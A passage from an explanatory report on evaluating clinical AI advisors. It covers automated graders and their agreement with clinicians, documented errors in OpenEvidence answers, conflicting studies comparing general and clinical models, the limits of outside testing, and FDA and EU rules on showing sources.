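Masimov and colleagues estimate that the process still cut wrong content roughly tenfold. The physician also checked 100 claims the checker had accepted for missed errors. The estimated error rate among accepted claims was 3.2% (plausible range 0.7% to 6.7%). At that rate, an answer with ten claims has a 28% chance of containing at least one error, assuming errors are independent. Over the plausible range, the chance runs from 7% to 50%.

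A stronger checker might do better. But a builder who uses any automatic checker should have a clinician review samples of both flagged and accepted claims, and should reject any rewrite that the guideline doesn't support.

### How well automated graders agree with clinicians

Language models now grade many medical answers because clinicians' time is expensive. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies of this practice in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*. Where researchers compared the grades with experts' judgments, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied substantially between tasks. A model that agrees with experts about whether an answer is clear, for example, may not be able to judge whether a dose is right.

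Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Masimov and colleagues had a second model judge 906 of the checker's decisions, and the two agreed on 74.2%. Cohen's kappa is a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

The reported kappa of 0.505 implies that the models would have agreed about 47.9% of the time by chance:

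(0.742 − 0.479) ÷ (1 − 0.479) = 0.505.

The models achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Researchers usually call this level moderate.

Even a fairly accurate grader raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong. A grader that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct claims would flag 40 wrong claims and about 48 correct ones. About 45% of the claims it flagged would be wrong, close to the share in the cardiology study.

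Models used as graders can also favour the first of two answers, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and answers from related models. Researchers can reduce these biases by changing the order of the answers, hiding which model wrote each one and repeating the grading. In the review by Zhao and colleagues, only 15 of the 41 studies that used a model as a grader reported any steps to control bias.

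Human ratings need checking too. Zhao and colleagues found that 94 of the 157 studies used them, but only 26 of those reported how well the raters agreed. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether a disagreement between a model and a clinician is larger than the usual disagreement between two clinicians.

### Errors found in OpenEvidence answers

Pharmacists and librarians at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of the American College of Clinical Pharmacy*. According to the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, they found mistakes in the dose it recommended for a heart drug. In an answer about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarized research that did not apply to the question. Bergsbaken recommends using AI tools only alongside other resources.

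These examples show that serious errors can occur, but not how often. They also involve inaccurate summaries of real sources. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note from Wisconsin's health librarians, points out that earlier evaluations largely overlooked this kind of error.

A tool can do very well in an evaluation that checks only whether its references exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and found no confirmed fabrications (*Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*). This is strong evidence that OpenEvidence rarely invents papers. The researchers did not test whether the papers supported the answers, which is where the Wisconsin team found problems.

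In October 2026 Doximity, which sells a rival clinical AI tool, reported that popular general models made dangerous dosing errors and that its own dose-checking tool did better (Hughes, 2026, *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously*). Doximity has a commercial interest in that result, so an independent team should repeat the test.

### General models against clinical tools

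In June 2026, researchers at NYU Langone Health published a study in *Nature Medicine* comparing OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which is based on a widely used medical reference work, with three general models. The general models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. Newer versions of all three are now available.

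The general models did better on all three tests. The table gives the scores for two of the tests, as reported in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

| System | 500 exam questions | 500 health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | above 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6% | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
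| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% |

The third test used 100 questions that NYU doctors had put to the hospital's internal version of GPT. The general models led again, and OpenEvidence tied with the AI summary in Google's search results, according to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*

OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and of "irredeemable" failings in their methods, according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*. Palmer reports that the company's main objections were that the exam questions and conversations were public, so the general models could have learned the answers in training; that NYU was developing a clinical model of its own; and that the researchers did not explain clearly how they had chosen the 100 doctors' questions.

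Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of Wolters Kluwer Health, which owns UpToDate, objected to the conversation test. OpenAI created the test, and language models grade the answers. Bonis argues that such graders tend to reward answers that resemble their own. He also considers the study too limited to show that either kind of product is better.

The objection about training data is reasonable for the two public tests, and the researchers acknowledged it. It does not explain the third result, because the doctors' questions were private. However, that test was small and came from one hospital, and the choice of questions may have affected the result.

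Two other studies from the same summer favoured the clinical tools. Three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached a team led by Jean Feng at the University of California, San Francisco, and supplied more than 600 questions from its own users. Doctors rated OpenEvidence's answers higher than those of three general models on five measures, including accuracy. Feng suggests that the choice of questions and the method of rating may explain the opposite results. The NYU questions tended to be short, while those from OpenEvidence's users were much longer.

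The other study came from ARISE, a research network that had built a test called NOHARM from real consultations with specialists. Clinical tools made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of the cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. The clinical tools came from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, and the differences among the four could be due to chance. The published analysis did not include UpToDate's tool.

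Missing recommendations were the most common cause of severe harm in the ARISE test. The test could detect omissions because its creators had rated a long list of possible responses to each case in advance.

Together, the three studies do not show that one kind of product is better. The ARISE result is the most informative about safety because its test measured harm directly and did not depend on one company's questions. None of the studies measured what happened to patients.

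### Why outside tests rarely find the faulty stage

An outside tester usually sees only the question, the answer and the references. If an advisor recommends the 2024 bladder cancer drug that the European Association of Urology has since removed, the builder may never have downloaded the 2025 guideline, or the quality filter may have rejected it. Extraction may have lost the list of changes, the search may have ranked it too low, or the model may have failed to use it. The answer could be the same in all five cases.

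Citations only slightly narrow down the possible causes of an error. If an answer gives 40 mg and the cited page gives 4 mg, the model may have misread the excerpt, or it may have correctly copied an error made when the text was extracted from the page. An outsider cannot tell which without the stored text.

Comparisons between products have the same problem. OpenEvidence and GPT-5.2 can differ in their language models, instructions, sources and search methods, so the NYU result is not evidence that retrieval made OpenEvidence worse. To test that, researchers would need to run the same model with and without the company's collection, as Kim and colleagues did with GPT-4o in the evaluation described earlier.

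Testers also have limited access. The NYU team had to enter every question by hand because clinical AI companies typically don't offer testers an API, a connection that lets a program submit questions. OpenEvidence and Doximity told Palmer that they would give selected researchers access. OpenEvidence would do so case by case, if it could comment on the methods.

Some experts cannot use the product. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who could not get in without the identification number that US clinicians use. She therefore could not assess the tool's sources or the precision of its searches, which librarians are trained to do.

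An API alone would allow larger tests but return only finished answers. To let outsiders find the faulty stage, companies could also provide the list of documents in the knowledge base, the excerpts retrieved for each question with their ranks, and the version of each component. If licences prevent companies from sharing full texts, outsiders could still answer many of the questions using document titles and short excerpts.

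Hospitals can help by reporting errors. In August 2026, the patient safety organization ECRI began accepting reports of AI problems through its reporting network (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). A report that includes the exact question, the full answer and the time would let the company that runs the advisor find the matching log entry.

### Legal requirements to show sources

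US law does not require every clinical advisor to show its sources, but it gives companies a strong reason to do so. Software for health professionals can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the current guidance, explains how the agency interprets them. The software must:

- not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings
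- display or analyse medical information, such as patient records, studies and guidelines
- support or provide recommendations to a health professional
- enable the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and so not rely primarily on them

These conditions come from a 2016 law, but the guidance is not binding. Palmer reports that clinical chatbots such as OpenEvidence currently operate without FDA regulation.

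The fourth condition concerns sources. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends identifying the software's purpose, intended patients and required information, and describing in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. A summary in the National Law Review also lists data sources, limitations and patient-specific context. These recommendations do not require each claim to link to an exact excerpt. A reference to a 100-page guideline may technically let a doctor review the basis for a dose, but few doctors would have time to find the relevant passage.

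In its 2026 guidance, the FDA treats urgency as a reason why a clinician may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation, according to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026). An advisor intended for emergencies could therefore count as a medical device even if its references are excellent.

The second condition is also relevant to omissions, because the FDA expects medical information other than patient data to be "accurate, reliable, not omitting material information, and supported by evidence". A dravolin excerpt that has lost its ciclosporin warning would arguably not meet this standard.

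The European Union's AI Act will classify most clinical AI systems as high risk, according to Alu and Oluwadare. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output. Neither article requires a source for each claim, though source records and visible quotations would help a company comply. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
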